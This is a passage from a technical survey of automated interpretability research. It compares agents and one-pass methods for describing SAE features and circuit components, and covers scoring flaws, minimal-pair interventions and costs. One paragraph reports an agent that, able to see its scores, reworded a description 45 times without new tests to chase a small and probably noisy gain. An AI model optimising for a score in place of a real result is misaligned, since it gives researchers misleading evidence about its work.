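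Describing a feature's limits precisely also does little to raise an explanation's detection score, because the random inactive passages rarely include near misses. For example, a note on whether the feature is active in "She lives so far away", where the phrase is about distance, would hardly raise the score and would give the scorer more text to misapply.

Another human-written description, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, although it was accurate when Parkhamchuk and Payne tested it by hand. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the scorer must have picked the wrong passages fairly consistently. It may have applied the word "nonstandard" differently from the person who wrote the description.

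These examples also help explain the agent's behavior. It could see its scores while it worked, and over successive versions its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times without further tests, for a gain of about 2%. It rarely used the tool for changing activations, because what it learned about the output didn't improve the score. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that a simple script, which tried several styles of description and kept the one with the highest score, beat both Delphi and the agent.

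### How much a score says about a description

A description can score high even if nobody reads it. The earlier discussion of *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* covered a rule based on the position of the marked tokens in fuzzing tests, but the number of marks is also a clue. In stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens and activating ones had 1.9. A rule based only on how many marks the inactive passages had was right 96.9% of the time, with the two kinds of passage weighted equally. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

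A second rule, which took the number only from the marks, scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Delphi's current version has a similar flaw, because it always marks the same position in inactive passages.

The language models in these tests didn't appear to use the number of marks, so their scores aren't necessarily inflated. The study also doesn't show that the published rankings of features are wrong. It proposes a stricter standard of evidence. The score should be higher than any such rule achieves on the same passages, and it should fall to the rule's level or below when the scorer gets a description of a different feature. Simulation on passages cut from ordinary text at random points gave a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so scores can depend on the description if researchers build the test carefully.

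Random variation is also a problem for an agent that uses scores as feedback. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for single features were unsteady, even though averages over many features were fairly steady. On the smaller of their two models, average detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. But when they drew new examples from the same collection, stable differences between features accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores on that model and 7% on the larger one. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

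An agent works on one feature at a time, so it gets noisy individual scores rather than steadier averages over many features. If it tries 45 wordings on the same examples and keeps the highest-scoring one, much of the gain may disappear on new examples.

### Agents that explain circuit components

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the related job of working out what each component in a *circuit* does. A circuit is a set of model components that together perform some task. Most of the components in the study were *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. In one of the six tasks, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

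The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It could see which tokens a head attended to, read partial predictions from inside the model it was studying, and replace a component's output with its value on another prompt. It also wrote its own prompts. For example, to find out whether one head depended on the people in the sentence, it tried a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. In the one-pass version, Claude Opus 4.1 received a fixed set of results and wrote its description without running further experiments.

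GPT-5 then judged whether each description matched the published explanation of that component. The agent did about as well as the one-pass version, with no consistent advantage across the six tasks.

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this comparison. Claude could list the components of the "Mary and John" circuit and their functions from memory, so both versions may have benefited from answers in their training data. To check, the team mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so Claude didn't rely on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy changed little, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the scrambled results or because it remembered the answer.

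The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers labelled one head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that discovered this would lose points for disagreeing with the label.

The team therefore tried a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads, and a good system should group heads that are close together. On average, the agent's groups were better than the one-pass groups on two of the five tasks tested and worse on three, and most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Faulty published answers therefore don't fully explain why the agent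 showed no advantage. But this measure checks only the grouping, so it could miss an improvement in the descriptions.

### Tests with near misses

Two further studies are more favourable to agents. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde used agents to interpret difficult SAE features. The agents formed hypotheses, tested them on new texts and revised them, and predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than current one-pass methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to be active on tokens that express parallels between concepts. The researchers argue that many supposedly uninterpretable features may simply be too difficult to explain in one attempt.

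The newest system is DAFI, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*. It describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. For the first part, it uses a score that addresses the main weakness of generative accuracy. A language model writes some texts that fit the description and some near misses that fall just outside it. The score combines the share of fitting texts that activate the feature, *A*, with the share of near misses that don't, *B*:

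$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. A description that is far too narrow might have *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.33.

| System | Features | Fitting texts that activate the feature | Near misses that don't | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| DAFI, first draft | 100 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
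| DAFI, final description | 100 | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| General coding agent, no budget limit | 25 | 97.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% |

SAGE's weaker result was on the near misses, where the features were active on 27% of the texts that its descriptions excluded, as we would expect if the descriptions were too narrow. DAFI's first drafts did better than SAGE's finished descriptions, perhaps because DAFI requires explicit exclusions from the start. The general coding agent, Claude Code, ran on the same language model as DAFI and did slightly better, though on fewer features, so a specialised agent may not be necessary.

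One of DAFI's cases comes close to a minimal pair. The agent placed each of 255,994 tokens from Gemma 2's vocabulary at the start of a text, and none of them activated the feature. It then put "Despite" in front of each one, and 39 of them activated it, including "flawless" and "soundness". The token was the same both times, so the difference must have come from adding "Despite", either because of the word itself or because it moved the token to a later position. Repeating the test with "Because" would show whether the feature depends on "Despite" in particular.

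The improvement from DAFI's first draft to its final description is probably somewhat overstated. DAFI refines a description for up to ten rounds, keeps the description from the best round and reports that round's scores. Suppose a description's true success rate is 80% and each round tests it on ten new texts. The chance of at least nine successes is 38% in one round, but 76% in the best of three. Scoring the chosen description on new texts would remove this selection bias.

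The near misses may also become easier as the description changes. DAFI usually responds to a poor result on near misses by adding exclusions to the description. If the agent has already found the excluded things to be inactive, and the language model bases its next near misses on them, the score will rise even if the description is no more accurate.

### Weak agents, poor scores or features without a simple meaning

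Three explanations could account for the disappointing results, and each predicts something different about the successes.

The first explanation is that the agents weren't good enough. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, forgot early findings, stuck with bad hypotheses and sometimes replaced a correct description with a worse one. InterpAgent's revisions were also worse with GPT-4o mini than with the two stronger models. But stronger models also write better first drafts, so a better model doesn't guarantee a larger gain from the loop. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, *SAEExplainer* reports a generative accuracy of 21% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini, and 39% for one-pass descriptions by GPT-5. The agents' weakness also doesn't explain why human experts scored lowest of all, or why an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 did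 no better on circuits than one pass.

The second explanation, faulty scores, accounts for the experts' results much better. In the "so far" case, a description lost 38.5 points for reasons that have little to do with what it covers. If the scores are at fault, agents should also do better when the test includes near misses, and DAFI's results fit that prediction, even allowing for some inflation. However, faulty scores don't prove that the agent's descriptions were better than Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the agent's descriptions shorter and easier to read, but they had built the agent and did not compare the descriptions blind.

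The third explanation is that some features have no simple meaning. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted their 27 features by how much of the total activation came from the most common token. The best description from any method scored 91.6% on average for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. They take this as weak evidence that the SAE limits how well any description can score. It is weak partly because a diffuse feature may need a longer description, and the same scorer does badly with those. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* also suggests that at least some difficult features become understandable after several rounds of testing.

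Poor scores are the best-supported explanation for Parkhamchuk and Payne's result, although their agent also had faults. The circuit result is harder to explain, because the agent had no clear advantage even on the measure that doesn't use published answers.

A direct test would give people Delphi's one-pass descriptions, the agent's descriptions and human descriptions of the same features, and ask them to predict which sentence in each new minimal pair activates the feature more. The people and models that wrote the descriptions should not have seen these pairs. If the agent's descriptions led to better predictions than Delphi's, the earlier scores missed a real improvement. If the human descriptions did well and the agent's didn't, the problem was with the agent. If all three did badly, the features may have no simple meaning, or may have one that nobody has found yet.

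## Grammatical pairs and what a feature does to the output

An agent such as SAGE starts from a feature and looks for the property it responds to. Researchers can also start from a grammatical contrast, search the model for the units that carry it, and change those units to see whether the output changes. The last step, an *intervention*, tests whether the model uses a unit, which activations on minimal pairs can't show.

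### Swapping "man" for "men" inside a model

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built an early benchmark for such interventions, with 29 grammatical tasks. In one example, "The man near him" should continue with "is" and "The men near him" with "are". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The man near him" and record the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word.
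2. Run it on "The men near him" and save its internal vector at one layer and one token, such as "men".
3. Run "The man near him" again, and at the matching place replace one part of the vector with the same part of the saved one.
4. Record the new probabilities of "is" and "are".

The part to replace is the amount of the vector that lies along one direction *a*, of length 1. If *b* is the vector from the "man" sentence and *s* the one from the "men" sentence, the new vector is

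$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Everything perpendicular to *a* stays as it was. For example, if *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (1, 5) and *s* is (4, 2), then *b*′ is (4, 5). The size of the effect is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \times \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

where *p* is a probability before the swap and *p*′ is one after it. Suppose "is" falls from 0.60 to 0.10 and "are" rises from 0.03 to 0.40. The effect is then ln(20 × 4), about 4.4. A swap that changes nothing scores zero.

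The token and layer chosen for the swap matter because the model moves information between tokens. One task uses "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any" because of the word "no". In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, information about the negation reached "that" in the early layers, "has" in the middle layers and "landed" in the later ones. A swap at "no" in a late layer would come too late to change the continuation.

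The researcher also has to find the direction *a*. They can train a probe to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, or subtract the average vector of one kind from that of the other. A third method, distributed alignment search, uses swaps during training and adjusts the direction to maximize their effect on the output. In the largest model tested, directions found this way had an average effect of 9.95, compared with 3.42 for those from probes and 0.01 for random ones.

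Much of that lead came from the training. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with meaningless answers, so that the direction had to make the model say "dog" for one kind of sentence and "give" for the other. After they subtracted the effect on this control task, the trained directions scored 2.48 and the probes 3.79.

### Why both sentences have to be grammatical

Acceptability tests pair an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, such as "The author near the senators is good" and "The author near the senators are good". Researchers check whether the model gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. BLiMP is a large collection of English minimal pairs used this way.

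This pair is useless for a swap. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the model's vectors for the subject are identical too, and swapping them would change nothing. From the verb onwards, the sentences differ both in the verb's number and in whether they contain an error, so swapping those vectors could carry over either difference.

Arora and colleagues therefore kept only the grammatical sentences from an older test suite and cut them off before the verb. "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" are both grammatical, just as *pat* and *bat* are both English words, and each has its own correct continuation.

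### Chinese and English contrasts in SAE features

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used minimal pairs to search for SAE features in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They took 99 English and 46 Chinese contrasts from linguistics textbooks and made 50 pairs for each, writing some by hand and generating the rest with language models. For the linking verb "be", one pair is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

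They scored each feature on two proportions. *Sufficiency* is how often adding the property turns the feature on, among pairs where it was off without it. *Necessity* is how often removing the property turns the feature off, among pairs where it was on. The harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the selected features, was as follows:

| Type of contrast | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Word structure | 0.64 | 0.75 |
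| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Meaning | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Use in context | 0.70 | 0.79 |

These scores are probably too high, because Jing and colleagues used the same 50 pairs to select the features and to score them. Some of the pairs are also flawed. The instructions called for grammatical sentences, but one pair for verb endings contrasts "He was able to stabilize the situation" with "He was able to stable the situation". A feature that separates these sentences may respond to the ending or to the grammatical error.

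In a further, more convincing check, a past-tense feature was active on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the sentences with *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* or *-ness*. But these controls include no phrases such as "talented pianist", where *-ed* has no past meaning, so they can't distinguish a feature for the past tense from one for the *-ed* spelling.

Jing and colleagues then tested a few features by setting each feature's activation to 10 or to zero while the model was writing. GPT-4o judged whether the property was more or less prominent than in the model's usual output. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of successes.

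| Property | Raised to 10 | Random features raised | Set to zero | Random features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Raising a feature beat the control for all five properties, but setting it to zero made a clear difference only for politeness. With 50 trials per condition, the four-point gap for past tense is a difference of two trials. In one politeness example, the model normally asked "May I have your phone number?" With the feature raised it asked "Can I please have your email address?", and with the feature at zero it asked "OK, what is your name?"

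An activation of 10 is also far above normal. In layer 8, where the past-tense feature is, the selected English features for word structure reached an average maximum of only 0.35, so the intervention set the past-tense feature to roughly 29 times that average. The resulting text had many more past-tense forms but was barely coherent.

### Units that separate pairs but may not matter

Other studies have tested the model's own neurons instead of SAE features. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* (2025) scores every neuron in a Qwen3 model on how reliably its activation at the last token separates the acceptable sentence in a pair from the unacceptable one. The pairs come from BLiMP and COMPS, a collection about the properties of concepts. Average scores peaked in early layers for pairs about sentence and word structure, and in middle to late layers for pairs that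 also involve meaning.

Such scores show where in the model the two sentences differ, but not whether the model uses that difference. The difference may come from something else that changed with the grammar, such as how common the words are.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used half of the pairs for each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast to find the 1% of a model's units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in the other half of the pairs. Across seven models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they set random units to zero. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model.

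The units were stable. When the team repeated the search on the other half of the pairs, 63 to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the contrast. But contrasts with more stable units did not show larger drops in accuracy. A unit can therefore separate pairs reliably without mattering much to the model's choice, so researchers have to test reliability and effect separately.

Hardy and Padó ran into this problem with SAE features they had selected for being more active on ungrammatical sentences. If such features detect errors and make the model avoid them, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features raised log-probability by an average of 0.26 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.23 for grammatical ones. Removing random features lowered both by about 0.02.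 Removing the selected features therefore had a clear effect on the output, but the effect was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence.

Hardy and Padó tested 13 kinds of error in six models. Only one kind, in GPT-2, met all three of their conditions with statistically significant results. This count is less informative than it looks because one condition is flawed. It is meant to require that removing features has a larger effect on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, but the formula compares the two log-probabilities after the removal, not how much each one changed. When only random features were removed, the ungrammatical sentences' log-probabilities were already 3.8 higher on average for words like "any" that need a negation, and 3.8 lower for reflexives and similar pronouns. Whether a contrast could pass therefore depended largely on this existing difference. The figures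 for subject–verb agreement don't depend on this condition.

Studies with probes have found a similar gap between what a model's vectors contain and what the model does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that how well a probe recovered the grammatical structure of BLiMP sentences did not explain how well the models did on the pairs. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did. The probe's scores correlated only moderately with those probabilities. This may mean that models have grammatical information they don't fully use. But a sentence's probability also depends on its topic and vocabulary, so there is no reason to expect a perfect correlation.

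### When a swap works by an unusual route

A successful intervention can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a swap may change the answer through a part of the model that is normally dormant, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recount. The earlier three-number example, in which an intervention changed a number that is normally zero, is a simple version of Makelov's argument. The formula for swaps helps show how a researcher could accidentally find a direction that works through a dormant part.

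Suppose two numbers in the vector are relevant. One is −1 after "man" and 1 after "men", but nothing later in the model reads it. The other is zero after both words, but would push the model towards "are" if it were ever positive. The vectors are then *b* = (−1, 0) and *s* = (1, 0), and the model normally chooses the verb by some other route. Now take the diagonal direction *a* = (1, 1)/√2:

$$b' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

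The second number is now 1, so the model switches to "are". This happens only because swapping along the diagonal turns a difference in the first number into a change in the second. Swapping the first number alone would have no effect, since the rest of the model doesn't use it, and swapping the second alone would have none either, since it is zero in both sentences. The result still makes the diagonal look like the direction for grammatical number.

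A method that trains the direction to change the output is especially likely to find the diagonal. Subtracting the average vectors would instead give (1, 0), and swapping along that direction would fail. It is therefore a warning sign if a trained direction has a large effect and the difference between the averages has none. Another warning sign is a swap that produces a value that never occurs when the model reads ordinary text, like the 1 in this example.

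Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using replacement values that occur naturally, comparing the result with equally large changes in other directions, and measuring outputs that the change shouldn't affect. With an SAE there is one more source of error, because its reconstruction is never exact. If a researcher replaces the model's vector with the SAE's version, the output may change because of what the SAE left out. The remedy is to keep the original vector *x* and add only the change in the feature:

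$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the feature's activation before the intervention, *f*<sub>i</sub>′ is the new value, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the feature's direction.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret too. If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature from one of them may change nothing, even though the model normally uses that feature. This could explain why setting single features to zero did so little in *LinguaLens*. But when Jing and colleagues changed up to four related features in the same layer at once, the effect relative to the controls hardly grew.

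### Features that are easier to describe by their effect

Some features are most usefully described by their effect on the output. The "so far" feature discussed earlier may be one of them. If it is active on "so" wherever "far" is likely to come next, then "makes *far* more probable" briefly describes every case. A description based only on inputs would have to list the contexts in which people say "so far".

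*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) presents two ways to describe a feature from its effects on the output. The first requires no input text. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with a vector *w*<sub>t</sub> for that token, so the product of *w*<sub>t</sub> and the feature's vector *d*<sub>i</sub> indicates how much feature *i* would raise the score of token *t*. This works best for features near the end of the model, because it ignores what later layers do with the feature. The second, Token Change, changes the feature's activation while the model runs and records which next tokens become more or less likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that combining descriptions of the input and the output gave a more faithful account of a feature than either alone.

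Minimal pairs of inputs can't replace testing what a feature does to the output. In Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues found a feature that is active on "progress" and related words. When they strengthened it, the model became more likely to write "whilst" and "enquiry", which are typical of British English. Input pairs would correctly establish that the feature responds to "progress", but testing more of them wouldn't reveal this effect on the output.

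### Testing both ends with DAFI

DAFI, the agent that Liu and colleagues built, tests outputs as well as inputs. It takes a text that activates the feature, strengthens the feature at the token where it is most active, and lists the next tokens whose scores rise or fall. It then describes what the feature promotes. To score the description, a language model picks out the listed tokens that fit it:

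$$\text{output score} = \frac{\text{rises on tokens that fit} - \text{falls on tokens that fit}}{\text{all rises}}$$

Suppose strengthening a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same 5 points but also includes "fierce", so it scores (5 − 2)/6, or 0.5. The subtraction penalises broad descriptions, much as near misses do on the input side.

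On 100 features, DAFI's descriptions averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, which doesn't revise its descriptions. A general coding agent with an unlimited budget reached 54.8% on 25 features. If DAFI has already seen the tokens used for scoring, part of its lead may come from fitting its descriptions to them. A test in new contexts would show how much.

DAFI also describes how the input and the output are connected, and a language model rates that description from 1 to 5. Two researchers judged 40 of these descriptions without knowing the ratings. One agreed with the model's ratings on whether the description was good enough for 95.0% of the features, and the other for 92.5%. After the agent had saved notes on what worked for 120 features, the share of new features that passed on input, output and connection rose from 58% to 92%.

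Of the 250 features, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues then sorted these 215 by how the two descriptions were related.

| Relation | Share | Active on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Puglia" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

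By this count, a description of the input alone would miss something about the output for 70.7% of the features. The figure depends on a judgment call in separating "same" from "related". Someone else might count tourism and Malibu as the same subject. The "related" group also includes a much looser connection, in a feature that is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting".

People and language models are good at finding connections. Annotators, for example, saw patterns in random directions of BERT. A simple control would be to pair each input description with the output description of a different feature and count how many of these pairs the judge calls related. If the count were high, many of the connections DAFI describes could be coincidences.

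The descriptions were still useful in practice. Liu and colleagues used them to choose features for steering Gemma 2 2B towards 500 concepts. They compared average steering performance while varying how many features each method kept, and the features DAFI chose performed 30.5% better than those chosen by a filter based on output scores alone.

Strengthening a feature shows what it can do to the output, which may differ from what it does at its normal strength. To find out whether the tourism feature normally helps the model predict "Malibu", a researcher could take travel articles that mention Malibu, set the feature to zero just before the name, and see whether the model gives the name a lower probability. Doing the same before an ordinary word in those articles would show whether the effect is specific to destinations.

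## What contrastive testing costs

Contrastive tests need new sentences, and a researcher has to pay for a language model or a person to write them. Published costs for testing one feature range from less than a cent to $1.70.

### The price of testing one feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of their agent, InterpAgent, on 26 features. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared it with a one-pass description from the same model.

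| Per feature | One-pass | InterpAgent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 | 23 |
| Time | 7.4 seconds | 176.3 seconds | 24 |
| Cost | $0.0002 | $0.0061 | 34 |

They also projected the cost for other models. The projection for GPT-4o mini is $0.002 per feature, less than a third of what they measured with that same model. Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and this helps explain the gap. GPT-4o mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so the measured run must satisfy

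$$n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} = 16{,}867, \qquad \frac{0.15\,n_{\text{in}} + 0.60\,n_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0061$$

The solution uses about 8,900 input tokens and 7,900 output tokens. The projection assumes only about 9,900 tokens in total, and its price implies that about 800 of them are output. The projected price is too low because both the total number of tokens and the share of output are too small, and the two errors contribute about equally.

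For GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March 2026, the projection is $0.124 per feature. It assumes a price of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is a third error, in the opposite direction from the first two. *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* (Willison, 2026) lists the actual price as $2.50 and $15. At that price, the measured token counts give $0.14 per feature, so the projection is close only because the errors nearly cancel.

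Prices have since moved in both directions. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, has cost $0.10 and $0.50 since 22 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). On 18 November, the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10 (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), and the frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). With the token counts measured for InterpAgent, a feature would cost about half a cent on Luna, 10 cents on Sol and 39 cents on Astra. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more because it would write more output than GPT-4o mini did.

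Parkhamchuk and Payne paid far more, $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, in a project that began in autumn 2025. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also a small model. One likely reason for the difference is that agents with tools usually send the whole transcript back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls, and each adds 2,000 tokens. The final transcript has 60,000 tokens, but the model has read

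$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 30) = 930{,}000$$

tokens by then. On Luna, that much input costs about 9 cents. Caching reduces the bill, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input that it has stored from an earlier call. With caching, the same run would cost less than 2 cents, plus the output.

SAGE, which ran on GPT-5, used about 26,500 tokens per turn. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, ten turns would cost between $0.53 if every token were input and $2.65 if every token were output. When Han and colleagues increased the number of starting hypotheses from ten to fifteen, token use rose by 19%, but predictive accuracy rose only from 0.664 to 0.667.

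### From one feature to a whole SAE

The next table shows these costs scaled up to an SAE with 16,384 features, a common size for one layer of a small model, and to one with a million.

| Method | Per feature | 16,384 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $3 | $200 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini (measured) | $0.0061 | $100 | $6,100 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4 (projected) | $0.124 | $2,000 | $124,000 |
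| InterpAgent, GPT-6 Luna (recalculated) | $0.005 | $80 | $4,900 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-6.2 Astra (recalculated) | $0.39 | $6,400 | $389,000 |
| Agent of Parkhamchuk and Payne, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $28,000 | $390,000 to $1.7 million |

Time is less of an obstacle. InterpAgent would need 33 days to test 16,384 features one after another, but about eight hours if 100 copies ran in parallel.

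One-pass description is much cheaper at any scale. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. By its token counts, a description and a scoring call on five passages take about 1,740 input tokens and 42 output tokens per feature. The updated cost for 1.5 million features is about $290 on GPT-6 Luna, $5,900 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $23,400 on GPT-6.2 Astra. InterpAgent on Luna would cost about $7,300, or 25 times as much as one pass on the same model.

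These one-pass figures leave out most of the scoring. EleutherAI's full detection test has 70 passages, so it needs 14 scoring calls per feature instead of one. Those 14 calls cost about ten times as much as writing the description. An agent would therefore add proportionally less to the bill of a researcher who already pays for full scoring.

### What a linguist pays for a judgment

Each test takes much more work in the field. Pasquereau (2022), in *Semantic elicitation in the field*, describes the routine for studying Seri, a language of north-western Mexico with about 900 speakers. For each hypothesis, Pasquereau prepares about ten pairs of a sentence and a context. If the hypothesis is right, speakers should give one answer for five of the pairs and the other answer for the other five. A questionnaire covers three or four hypotheses in random order, and at least six speakers judge every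 item. Sessions last about an hour, and a questionnaire meant for one session often takes longer.

A speaker who finishes 30 to 40 items in an hour is therefore near the upper limit, and 15 to 20 an hour is realistic if the questionnaire takes two sessions. Six speakers would need 6 to 12 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their wages would come to $150 to $300 per questionnaire, or roughly $40 to $100 per hypothesis. Group sessions with up to four speakers save the linguist time but don't reduce the total paid to speakers.

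Contrastive testing requires preparation and training as well as wages for judgments. Before the sessions, Pasquereau goes through every item with a main consultant, who translates sentences and looks for anything unintentionally odd. This consultant now works full time during field trips. Some items need drawings. Speakers new to the work need one or two introductory sessions, and everyone needs training when a task is new or hasn't come up for a while. Of the 23 Seri speakers in Pasquereau's records, only nine do semantic work.

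The number of judgments also depends on the speakers' patience. Truth-value judgments take the most concentration, and fatigue can shorten a session. With minimal pairs, speakers also notice that the linguist keeps asking nearly the same question, and they may conclude that the linguist isn't listening or doesn't trust them.

Testing a single sentence can take months. Pasquereau wanted to know whether a Seri verb form for repeated events could appear in "Maria wrote a letter" if she wrote only one letter. One speaker accepted the sentence in November 2017. The following April, a second speaker rejected it in every context Pasquereau offered, and of three more speakers, two rejected it and one accepted it. Then, at an informal evening with several speakers, one of them thought of a very long letter that Maria writes in stages. Someone who had firmly rejected the sentence now agreed that it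 was possible, and the next four recorded judgments were all positive. The slow part was finding the right context, and the same may be true of features. A model can process a test sentence with very little compute, but someone still has to think of the sentence that distinguishes the hypotheses.

### Running the model and checking the pairs

A one-pass method covers all features in one run over a corpus, such as the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. Contrastive tests need new runs for each feature. InterpAgent writes 24 texts per hypothesis, so testing five hypotheses for one feature takes 120 texts, or about 2,400 tokens at 20 tokens per text. For 16,384 features, that adds up to about 39 million tokens, roughly four times the size of the corpus.

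This takes little compute for a model with two billion parameters. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 400 billion would need about 200 times as much. Features that depend on a long context also take more compute, because every test text has to include that context. A thorough search can require many texts even for a single feature. DAFI's experiment with the word "Despite" used more than half a million short texts. Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models, because the providers don't give them access to internal activations.

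Someone also has to check that the pairs are minimal. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that language models were poor at writing texts that almost contain a concept. Newer models are better at this, but a mistake in one of these near misses can still look like a discovery about the feature. A program can easily check that two sentences have the same number of tokens and differ in only one place, but not whether the new word changed anything besides the intended property, as "painted" and "green" did in the tense example.

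If a person needs 30 seconds to check a pair, 20 pairs take ten minutes. At an assumed $30 an hour, that costs $5 per feature, several times what the agent costs. Checking every pair for 16,384 features would take about 2,700 hours and cost about $82,000.

Checking a random sample takes less time than reading every pair. If a researcher reads 60 randomly chosen pairs and finds no faulty ones, the share of faulty pairs in the full set is probably below 5%. That is acceptable for an average over many features, but the researcher should read every pair that supports a claim about a particular feature.

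### False findings among thousands of features

Testing many features also produces false positives. Suppose a researcher runs five minimal pairs through an SAE with 16,384 features and keeps every feature that is more active on the first sentence in all five pairs. A feature whose activations differ only by chance would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing. If all the features were like that, about 512 would pass. The actual number of false positives would be lower because most features are inactive on both sentences, but it could easily exceed the number of real findings.

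The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if only chance is at work, and each feature's *p*-value must now be below about 0.000003. To meet that threshold, the researcher would need 19 pairs instead of five, all with the same outcome.

InterpAgent's search for features uses a more lenient method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It aims to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those the researcher keeps. The researcher ranks the *p*-values of all *m* features from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

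$$p_k \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *q* is the tolerated rate. The first *k* features pass. With 16,384 features and a rate of 10%, the 40th feature needs a *p*-value of at most 0.00024 if exactly 40 are to pass. About four of those 40 could be false.

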